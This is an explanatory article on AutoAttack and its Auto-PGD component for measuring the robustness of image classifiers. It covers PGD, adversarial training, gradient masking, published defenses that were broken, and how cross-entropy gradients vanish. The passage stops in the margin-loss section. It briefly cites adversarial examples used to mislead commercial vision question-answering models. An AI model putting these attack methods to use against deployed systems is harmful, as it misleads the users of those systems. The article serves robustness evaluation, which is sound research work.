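# AutoAttack: a parameter-free ensemble of attacks for measuring adversarial robustness

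## What robust accuracy measures and why published figures were unreliable

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attack algorithms that measures how often an image classifier still gives the right answer on inputs slightly altered to cause mistakes. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen published it in 2020. The user supplies a model, test images and a limit on the size of the alterations, and does not have to tune anything. Researchers soon began treating the result as the standard figure for any new defense, meaning a method of building or training a classifier to withstand such alterations.

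The alterations can be too small for a person to notice. In the best-known demonstration, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a neural network classify it as a gibbon. The weakness persists in current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques known for about a decade to mislead commercial models that answer questions about pictures. They call the problem largely unsolved.

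### Classifiers, threat models and the usual bounds

A classifier with K classes is a function g that takes an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns K scores called logits. It predicts the class with the highest logit. If g classifies x correctly, an adversarial example for x is another image z, within a small allowed distance of x, that g misclassifies.

The threat model is the set of images the attacker may choose from, here all valid images z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖z − x‖ measures the size of the change. Under the l∞ norm, this is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel value by up to ε. Under the l2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

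*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) mostly used the bounds that had become customary by then. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual l∞ bound is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by eight levels on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, it is 4/255. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits mostly stay legible under much larger changes, it is 0.3. For the l2 norm, Croce and Hein used bounds of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. A meaningful l∞ bound must be below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey and no classifier can do better than guess.

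Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm bound. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this kind of threat model is highly limited. They defend it because it is exact enough to make claims refutable, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, robustness to small l∞ changes is no evidence of robustness to other changes, such as rotating the image.

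### An upper bound and a lower bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right at every point of the threat model. With S(xᵢ) for the allowed set around the i-th of n test images:

true robust accuracy = (number of i for which g is correct at every z in S(xᵢ)) / n

Nobody can check every z. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at a bound of 8/255 each of them can take up to 17 levels even if the attacker moves only in whole steps. So evaluators run an attack A, a search procedure that returns one candidate A(xᵢ) from the allowed set, and count this instead:

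measured robust accuracy = (number of i for which g is correct at xᵢ and at A(xᵢ)) / n

The condition in the second formula is weaker because it checks only xᵢ and A(xᵢ), two members of S(xᵢ). Measured robust accuracy is therefore never lower than true robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image. If an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and the measured figure can't be used to tell which. When two correct measurements use the same model and test images, the lower one therefore comes from the stronger attack and is always the better estimate.

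Ordinary test accuracy is an unbiased estimate, and a larger sample brings it closer to the true value. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a measurement against an attack instead errs only by overstating robustness. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between the true worst-case loss, averaged over the data, and the loss that the attack attains. A stronger attack reduces this difference, but more test images do not.

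When two attacks defeat a model on different images, an evaluator can combine them by counting an image as robust only if both fail on it. The result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count over comparing the attacks' average results.

A certificate bounds the true figure from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no z in S(xᵢ) changes the decision, and the share of correctly classified test images with such a proof is the certified robust accuracy. Hence:

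certified ≤ true ≤ measured

Occasionally the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy coincide. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes an MNIST classifier for which, at an l∞ perturbation bound of 0.1, the method found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the samples and certified all the rest. Robust accuracy on those samples is therefore exactly 95.62%. But the perturbation bound was small and the data set was easy. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) notes that lower bounds are usually too small to be useful unless training aims to raise them, and that the methods of the time did not scale to ImageNet. For most published defenses, then, the upper bound was all anyone had, and it might be arbitrarily loose.

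### PGD and adversarial training

The search that nearly everyone ran was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It treats the attack as an optimisation problem: choose a loss L that is high when the classifier does badly on the correct class, and look within the allowed set for the image that maximises it. The customary loss was cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the l∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

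xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

The attack starts from x₀, the original image plus random noise within the bound. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size η, which stays fixed throughout the attack. (For the l2 norm, the attack instead scales the gradient to unit length.) The projection P then returns the result to the allowed set. For l∞, this only requires clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. The attack stops after a set number of steps, and the user may restart it from new random points and keep the best outcome. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

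PGD leaves the user to choose the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and these choices affect the measured robust accuracy. When Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their own MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, they measured a robust accuracy of 93.2% with 40 steps and one start, but 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

That network came from adversarial training, the defense that the same paper brought into general use. Ordinary training picks the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss near each image:

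minimise over θ the average of [ max over z in S(x) of L(θ, z, y) ]

where y is the correct label. The inner maximum is precisely the attacker's problem, so PGD stands in for it: at each training step the procedure attacks the current model and trains it on the adversarial examples that result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 this gave 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack. The price was accuracy on unaltered images, which fell to 87.3% from the 95.2% that the same kind of network reaches with ordinary training.

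Mądry and colleagues also gave a reason to trust PGD as a test. They restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the many local maxima it reached had very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. However, their evidence came from networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and the conjecture was less reliable when others used PGD to test defenses of quite different design.

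### Gradient masking

*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) gives the simplest example of how an evaluation can go wrong. A classifier that outputs probabilities is changed to output only the name of the most likely class. A tiny change to the image now leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction in which to move. But the classifier still assigns every image to the same class as before, so all its adversarial examples remain. This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker but the model becomes no more robust. An attacker can get around it by training a substitute model to imitate the original's answers, attacking the substitute, and using the resulting adversarial examples against the original. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced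 the term "gradient masking", demonstrated this method against defended models.

Masking can be unintentional. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied networks adversarially trained with a one-step attack. Such training can succeed by making the model robust, or by curving its loss surface so sharply around each image that a single gradient step points in a misleading direction. The paper found the second outcome. A one-step attack that used an ImageNet model's own gradients produced an error rate of 26.6%, which made it weaker than adversarial examples made on a different, undefended network, which produced 36.3%.

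Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is a useful diagnostic because the white-box attack should do at least as well. It can use the model's parameters and gradients as well as its outputs, while a black-box attack can use at most the outputs. If the black-box attack does better, the white-box attack was not working properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists further warning signs, including one-step attacks beating iterative ones, random sampling finding adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, and attacks with no limit on distortion failing to reach 100% success.

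An adaptive attack goes beyond white-box access because it is designed around how one particular defense works. If the defense contains a component with no usable gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA). If the defense is randomized, the attacker can average gradients over several runs (expectation over transformation, EOT). Security engineers have long assumed that the adversary knows the design of the system. Carlini and colleagues make the same assumption, and they consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited value.

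### Defenses published and broken

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses published at ICLR 2018 as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

Simple attacks were sometimes enough to show that a published figure was too high. In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow reported in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that training a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial counterpart had raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. Later that year, Logan Engstrom and two colleagues reduced the accuracy of a model of this kind to 0.6%. Mosbach and colleagues then examined related methods, including logit squeezing, which penalises large logits during training. They attacked their logit-squeezing model on MNIST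 using PGD with the same loss throughout, changing only the settings. The model kept 70.6% accuracy under the default settings (40 steps, one start), 39.0% with a larger step size and 200 steps, and 5.0% when they also used 10,000 restarts. Under the same three settings, an adversarially trained model kept 95.2%, 92.7% and 88.0%.

| Defense | Data set and l∞ bound | Earlier or default test | Stronger attack | Measured by |
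|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (cleans the image first) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | below 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | MNIST, 0.3 | 95.2% | 88.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |

Rankings of defenses meant little because the error in the published figures varied greatly from one defense to the next, as the first two columns of percentages show. Subtracting a fixed amount from every figure would not have corrected the order.

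One response was a set of guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. They describe robustness as a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack works, and urge researchers to try as hard as they can to break their own defenses. Their long checklist includes stating the threat model, doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack improves, and trying at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. They also warn against following the list mechanically, because its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. Independent checks were rare and laborious. Carlini and colleagues estimated that there was one re-evaluation for every ten defense papers, and for the ICLR 2018 study, re-implementing the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

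*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they chose from leading conferences. Many authors had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense without refitting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that each defense needs its own careful analysis.

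Croce and Hein found in their experiments that even researchers who tried to follow the evaluation guidelines had overstated robustness. They attributed this to the lack of a reliable protocol that didn't need tuning for each new defense. They designed AutoAttack to run automatically with the same settings on every model, take no more computation than typical evaluations, and combine attacks different enough that where one fails, another is likely to succeed. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD with an automatic step size. When Croce and Hein ran the full ensemble on about fifty published models, it measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for nearly all of them.

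Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and say that it is not the ultimate adversarial attack. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but high accuracy is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which an adaptive attack may lower.

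## How Auto-PGD sets its own step size

The two versions of PGD in AutoAttack are the same attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), run with different loss functions. APGD takes the same kind of steps as ordinary PGD, but it starts with very large ones and shortens them when the search stops making progress.

### Three faults in ordinary PGD

Croce and Hein treat the loss function as a separate problem and find three faults in the search itself.

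One weakness of standard PGD is its fixed step size η. A pixel value that is closer than η to its best setting can overshoot on one step, return on the next, and keep oscillating. A smaller η lets the value get closer but slows the search across the allowed set. Even on convex problems, where every local optimum is global, a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence.

Evaluators still get misleading results when they choose the step size badly. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests classifiers for tabular cybersecurity data. In the conference paper that preceded it, PGD was weaker than the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack it is supposed to improve on. This happened because PGD's ten steps of 0.01 could move a value by at most 0.1, while the one-step attack's single step of size ε goes straight to the edge of the allowed set. PGD became steadily stronger as the step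 size grew from 0.005 to 0.10, and it overtook the one-step attack from 0.05 upwards.

Another fault is that nothing in PGD depends on the budget, the number of iterations the user allows. Croce and Hein show that the loss levels off after a few iterations. It keeps rising for longer only when the steps are extremely small, and those runs do not give better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

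Finally, PGD does not adjust to its progress, so it continues in the same way whether the loss has risen at all of the last twenty steps or at none of them.

### The algorithm

APGD takes a loss L, the allowed set around the image, a starting point x₀ and a budget of N iterations. The budget determines a list of checkpoints, and the bound ε determines the initial step size, η = 2ε.

1. Take one ordinary PGD step from x₀ to x₁. Store whichever of the two points has the higher loss as x_best.
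2. From the current point xₖ, take a PGD step of size η to a provisional point zₖ₊₁.
3. Combine this step with the previous move to get the next point, xₖ₊₁.
4. If the loss at xₖ₊₁ is higher than at x_best, store xₖ₊₁ as the new x_best.
5. If k is a checkpoint, test two conditions. If either holds, halve η and put x_best in the place of xₖ₊₁.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return x_best.

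In the l∞ version, steps 2 and 3 are

zₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + 0.75 · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

where P is again the projection onto the allowed set. The first line is ordinary PGD. The second adds momentum: the attack makes three quarters of the new move and adds a quarter of the previous one. Croce and Hein write the weight 0.75 as α. They included momentum because the early steps are so large that they wanted to keep some of the earlier direction.

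A single pixel value shows the effect. Let ε be 8/255, measure everything in units of 1/255, and suppose that the value has stayed at +8 from its original for two steps. The gradient now points down. A PGD step of 16 takes the value to −8, but with momentum it goes only to 8 − 12 = −4. If the gradient points up at the next step, the value moves to −4 + 9 − 3 = +2. If it points down again, the formula gives −4 − 3 − 3 = −10, and the second projection returns this to −8. Without momentum, a step of 2ε would send the value to exactly +8 or −8 every time, because 16 units are enough to cross the whole allowed range from any position. (The example assumes that the pixel is not so dark or so bright that the limits 0 and 1 interfere.)

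At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step if at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Condition 1:** since the last checkpoint, fewer than 75% of the steps have raised the loss.
- **Condition 2:** APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The 75% threshold is the constant ρ. Condition 1 counts any step that raises the loss, even if the rise is tiny and the new point is worse than x_best. Condition 2 covers a case that this count misses. A search could climb for five small steps, return to its starting point on the sixth, and repeat this indefinitely without making progress. Condition 1 would never apply, because five of every six steps would raise the loss.

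After halving the step size, APGD returns to x_best, the best point found so far, because shorter steps search a smaller neighbourhood and the one around x_best is the most promising. Croce and Hein call this a restart, but it happens within a single run and is separate from PGD's random restarts.

APGD does all this separately for each image. The Python library torchattacks, which implements APGD, stores one step size per image and halves it only for images that meet a condition. Two images in the same batch can therefore finish with very different step sizes. The bookkeeping adds almost no computation, since each iteration still needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, as in PGD.

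### The checkpoints

The j-th checkpoint comes after a fraction pⱼ of the budget, rounded up to a whole iteration:

wⱼ = ⌈pⱼ · N⌉, with p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

The difference pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ is the length of the most recent period as a share of the budget. Each period is 0.03 shorter than the one before it, but never shorter than 0.06. The lengths are therefore 0.22, 0.19, 0.16, 0.13, 0.10, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06. This puts the checkpoints at 0.22, 0.41, 0.57, 0.70, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.99 of the budget. The next checkpoint would be at 1.05, after the attack ends.

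With N = 100 and ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. The first period has 22 steps, and 75% of 22 is 16.5, so APGD keeps the step size at 16/255 only if at least 17 of those steps raise the loss. The last column of the table gives the smallest possible step size after each checkpoint, which assumes APGD has halved it every time.

| Checkpoint (iteration) | Steps in the period | Rises needed to avoid condition 1 | Smallest possible step afterwards |
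|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2/255 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5/255 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125/255 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625/255 |

If 12 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, APGD halves the step size to 8/255 and returns to x_best. If 16 of the next 19 steps raise the loss, it keeps 8/255 at iteration 41. Condition 2 cannot apply there because APGD halved the step size at the previous checkpoint. It can apply at iteration 57, where APGD would halve the step size if none of the previous 16 steps had set a new best, even if all 16 had raised the loss. The last checkpoint has little effect because at most one step remains after it.

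The torchattacks code halves the step when the number of rises is at most 75% of the period, whereas the published rule halves it only when the number is below 75%. At a budget of 100, this can change the outcome only in the third period, which has 16 steps, because 75% of 16 is 12 and the other periods' thresholds are not whole numbers.

### Large steps first, and the role of the budget

APGD uses most of its iterations to explore widely. Through iteration 57 the step size is at least 4/255, half the bound, even if APGD halves it at every opportunity. After that it may shrink quickly. If APGD halves the step size at every check, the gradient steps after iteration 80 can move a pixel value by only about 6/255 in total, less than the distance from the original image to the edge of the allowed set. The last twenty iterations can then only improve on a point near the one already reached.

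Croce and Hein justify this order by the success of random restarts in ordinary PGD. That success suggests that good points are scattered across the allowed set, so a search that stays near its starting point will miss many of them. They also expect short steps to raise the loss more often than long ones, though by less each time. Short periods are therefore reasonable late in the run, because it takes fewer steps to tell whether a local search is still making progress, and frequent checks let the step size fall soon enough to help.

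Because the checkpoints are fractions of N, a larger budget changes the path of the search as well as its length. Two PGD runs with the same starting point and step size, one of 100 iterations and one of 1,000, are identical for the first 100 iterations. In APGD, the longer run reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 220, so it is still taking steps of 16/255 when the shorter run has already finished its fine search. The longer run's loss at iteration 100 is therefore a poor guide to what a 100-iteration run would have achieved. An evaluator who wants to know whether more iterations would help has to run the attack again with a larger N. The larger budget gives the search more time at each step size, but it doesn't allow a finer final step, since there are eight checkpoints in either case.

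Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD with momentum on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained with Mądry's adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that uses a different training loss. They ran APGD with six budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations, and PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. On 1,000 test images per model, APGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss than PGD at every budget and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With larger budgets, APGD's loss rose more slowly and ended higher, as expected from its schedule. PGD's loss levelled off at a lower value with every step size. The PGD runs used the same momentum term, so momentum alone cannot explain the difference.

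Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, found that APGD did poorly with 20 or fewer total iterations and that its results stabilised only after about 500. However, they divided the small budgets among five restarts, so 20 iterations meant five runs of four steps each, which is too few for a long exploratory phase followed by a fine search. The result is a good reason not to split a small budget, but it is weak evidence about a single run of 20 iterations.

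### APGD against PGD on 43 models

The broader test used the 43 deterministic models in the re-evaluation that were designed for l∞ robustness. Croce and Hein attacked each model with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. APGD and every PGD version had 100 iterations and five restarts. They repeated the comparison with cross-entropy, the margin loss, and their own DLR loss, which divides the margin loss by a gap between logits. Among the PGD versions, the one with momentum and a step size of ε/4 most often did best for each of the three losses.

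| Loss | Models on which APGD matched or beat all six PGD versions | Average robust accuracy, APGD | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum, ε/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

A difference of one or two points in the average is modest, and the cross-entropy results for individual models are more mixed than the count of 32 would imply. Two of the 32 are ties. APGD beat the best PGD version by more than one point on only three models and trailed it by more than one point on six. Running all six PGD versions on every model and keeping the lowest figure each time would have given an average of about 53.6%, slightly better than APGD's 54.00%.

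But that evaluator would have needed six attacks per model to get that result, because no single step size works for every model. For a CIFAR-10 defense that restricts the network's hidden features, robust accuracy under plain PGD was 17.04% with a step of ε/10 and 4.39% with 2ε. For a defense that regularises the network's Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives), it was 1.89% with ε/10 and 9.67% with 2ε. Under APGD, the two defenses had robust accuracies of 4.48% and 1.90%, both within a tenth of a point of the best PGD result, so avoiding a bad step size matters more here than the average gain.

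Liu and colleagues later compared PGD and APGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, giving PGD one run of 500 iterations and APGD ten runs of 50. APGD found adversarial examples for 0.73% of the data set where PGD had failed, while PGD found them for less than 0.03% where APGD had failed. Some of APGD's advantage may come from its ten starting points.

The evidence for an automatic step size comes from the l∞ results, because the step size made little difference for the l2 norm. On the six l2 models in Croce and Hein's comparison, APGD and the best PGD version were never more than 0.05 points apart with cross-entropy, and a poor choice among the six PGD versions worsened the result by at most 0.4 points.

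### Models on which the largest step works best

With cross-entropy, APGD trailed the best attack by more than a point on six models. On five of them, the best attack was plain PGD with the extreme step size of 2ε. These five are all CIFAR-10 models, trained with four different methods.

| Training method | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | PGD with momentum, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 66.79% | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% |
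| Adversarial interpolation | 71.42% | 62.52% | 68.88% | 69.36% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 58.24% | 51.29% | 54.17% | 54.80% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first model | 60.61% | 54.96% | 56.89% | 57.19% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second model | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% |

As the pixel example showed, plain PGD with a step of 2ε sends every value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range. The search therefore moves between corners of the allowed set, using the gradient only to pick the next one. Croce and Hein describe this as an "informed random search". On a normal adversarially trained model, it does worse than PGD with smaller steps. On defenses where it does better, the gradient must be a poor guide to where the loss is high, and Croce and Hein conclude that these defenses probably reshape the loss surface in a way that defeats gradient-based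 attacks, which is known as gradient masking. An evaluator who finds that 2ε beats every smaller step has reason to suspect it.

The table also suggests that momentum keeps APGD from benefiting from its large first steps. APGD's figures are all within one point of those for PGD with momentum at 2ε, and both attacks are much weaker than plain PGD at 2ε. Plain PGD seems to succeed on these models by jumping between corners, and momentum softens those jumps. If so, most of APGD's deficit comes from the momentum term and little from halving the step too early. This remains a conjecture because Croce and Hein did not test APGD without momentum on these models.

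None of the figures in the table is close to the models' true robustness. The full ensemble measures between 27% and 37% on the same five models, so PGD and APGD both give poor estimates, and the table only shows which is closer.

The sixth model, an MNIST defense based on a kernel mapping, fits this explanation less well. With cross-entropy, all six versions of PGD reduced its accuracy to between 20.2% and 20.7%, whatever the step size, and APGD reduced it to 23.83%. With the margin loss, all seven attacks reduced it to 0%. Changing the step size cannot make up for a loss function that points the search in the wrong direction. The two ties, which both come from a single defense, have a similar cause. On that defense's CIFAR-10 model, all seven attacks stopped at 78.94% with cross-entropy but reached between 40% and 43% with the margin loss.

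### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call APGD "parameter-free" because they used one set of values for every model, data set and norm in the paper, and left the user to choose only the iteration budget. The term isn't literally true, since APGD contains at least seven constants: the initial step of 2ε, the momentum weight, the threshold of 75%, the factor of two by which the step shrinks, and the numbers 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 in the schedule. Croce and Hein acknowledge that one could adjust them. AutoAttack fixes the budget too, at 100 iterations per run.

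With fixed constants, two groups that attack the same model should get nearly the same result. A tuned attack's result depends on how hard the evaluator tried, and people who test their own defense have little incentive to keep trying once the number looks good. However, the constants will suit some models badly, such as the five in the table.

A fixed schedule can also remove the need to tune the step size. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two such schedules that other attacks use over 100 iterations, both starting from 2ε as APGD does. GAMA-PGD divides the step by ten at iterations 60 and 85. The MD attack lowers it to zero along a cosine curve in the first half of the run and repeats this in the second. Both attacks reduce the step at the same iterations for every image, whether or not the search is still making progress, whereas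 APGD's schedule only sets when the step can be reduced.

The constants don't carry over to every threat model. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, adapted APGD to the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, and they had to replace most of the rules. The l1 version starts with a step of ε, checks every 4% of the budget, divides the step by 1.5 instead of 2, and never goes below ε/10. Each check looks at how many pixel values the best perturbation changes, rather than how often the loss rose. If that number has stopped falling, the step shrinks, and otherwise it goes back to ε. The user still chooses only the budget, because the designers tuned the rest for this norm beforehand. The original constants aren't necessarily the best for l∞ either. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports gains of roughly 0.4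 to 0.9 points over APGD from changing the search direction and the step-size control together.

Software can reintroduce these choices. For example, torchattacks lets the user set ρ, and its default budget is 10 steps instead of 100. At 10 steps, the code first checks progress after two steps and then after every step, so any later step that fails to raise the loss immediately halves the step size. If a paper reports an APGD result without the budget, the attack may have been weaker than the one in AutoAttack.

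## The two loss functions and why cross-entropy can fail

AutoAttack runs APGD with two losses, cross-entropy (CE) and a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Croce and Hein devised DLR because the CE gradient can fall to zero without any change in the model's decisions.

### Cross-entropy and its gradient

Let z₁, …, z_K be the logits at an image and y the correct class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which CE follows:

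pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

A step along this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises each wrong logit in proportion to its probability. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities or the gradient, but multiplying all the logits by a constant changes both. When the model gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0 and every term in the gradient is tiny.

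In exact arithmetic, tiny gradients would not hurt an l∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, because an entry of 10⁻³⁰ moves a pixel value as far as an entry of 1. But the sign of 0 is 0, so once the computer rounds an entry to zero, the attack stops changing that pixel value.

### How a confident model produces exact zeros

Neural networks usually run in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits. Let Δ be the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit of any other class.

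1. To avoid overflow, the software subtracts the highest logit from all of them. The exponential for the correct class becomes exp(0) = 1, and the largest of the others is exp(−Δ).
2. When Δ exceeds about 17, exp(−Δ) is too small to register when the software adds it to 1. The sum rounds to 1, so p_y is exactly 1 and the coefficient p_y − 1 is exactly 0. The gradient still has terms that raise the wrong logits, but nothing in it lowers the correct one.
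3. When Δ exceeds about 104, exp(−Δ) is smaller than any positive number the format can hold, and it becomes 0 too. Every coefficient is now 0, and so is the whole gradient.

On some hardware, which rounds the smallest numbers to zero, the coefficients become zero at a gap of about 87. In half precision (16 bits), a gap of about 17 is enough. Individual gradient entries can become zero sooner, because backpropagation multiplies the coefficients by other small numbers on the way to the pixels.

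A wide gap between logits does not show that a classifier is robust. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 100 makes the gaps 100 times as wide, but the classifier still makes the same decision on every image and has the same adversarial examples.

Ordinary training can unintentionally widen the gaps between logits. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) points out that a network can learn to classify an adversarial example correctly just by enlarging its weights, which scales up the logits, and that unchecked growth makes the gradient vanish.

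Defensive distillation, an early defense, had the same effect. It divides the logits by a constant T during training and omits the division afterwards, so the network learns logits about T times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the sum of the absolute logits on MNIST averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled with T = 100. Distillation had cut the success rate of an existing attack to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner restored the division by T before computing gradients, made two smaller changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images.

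### The rescaling experiment

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 model from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon, Haim et al., 2019). The defense finds points on the network's decision boundary during training and pushes the boundary away from the training images. Croce and Hein attacked the model on 1,000 test images with 100 iterations of PGD on the CE loss, at an l∞ bound of 0.031. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss, and recorded robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero.

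With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits reduced the share of zeros without changing the model's decisions, and this alone brought the measured robust accuracy much closer to the true value. On the full test set, the model classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. PGD and APGD with CE all reduced its accuracy only to 78.94%, while the full ensemble reduces it to 40.22%.

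Atzmon and colleagues found the weakness themselves while revising their paper and published results for two losses. Under 20-step PGD with CE, their network kept 79.74% accuracy, compared with 47% to 53% for four adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. With the margin loss, it kept 43.17%, the lowest of the five networks.

Dividing the logits by a fixed number before computing CE does not work for every model, because the right divisor depends on the model and the logits can also be too small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) studied a defense that weights training images unequally, and made PGD stronger against it by multiplying the logits by 10. The paper attributes the gain to a stronger gradient. The formula for ∇CE suggests another reason. When the logits are small, the wrong classes have nearly equal probabilities,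 so each step pushes towards all of them at once. Multiplying the logits concentrates the push on the most probable one.

An attack can also choose a new scaling factor at each step. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues divide the logits by the current gap between the two largest, then multiply them by a constant chosen to minimise rounding error.

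### When cross-entropy aims at the wrong point

CE can also fail in exact arithmetic, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the model's decision depends on which class has the highest probability. Suppose an attack on a three-class model can reach two images. At the first, the correct class has probability 0.40 and the others have 0.30 each. At the second, the correct class has 0.45 and a wrong class has 0.50. CE is higher at the first image (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second is an adversarial example.

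*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a classifier for which the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy (CE) leaves the decision unchanged, while another of the same Euclidean length, found by maximising a margin, changes it. With K classes, a CE above log K guarantees an error and a CE below log 2 guarantees a correct decision. For ten classes, the decision can be either correct or wrong when the CE is between 0.69 and 2.30.

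### The margin loss

The margin loss compares the correct class directly with its closest rival:

margin = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

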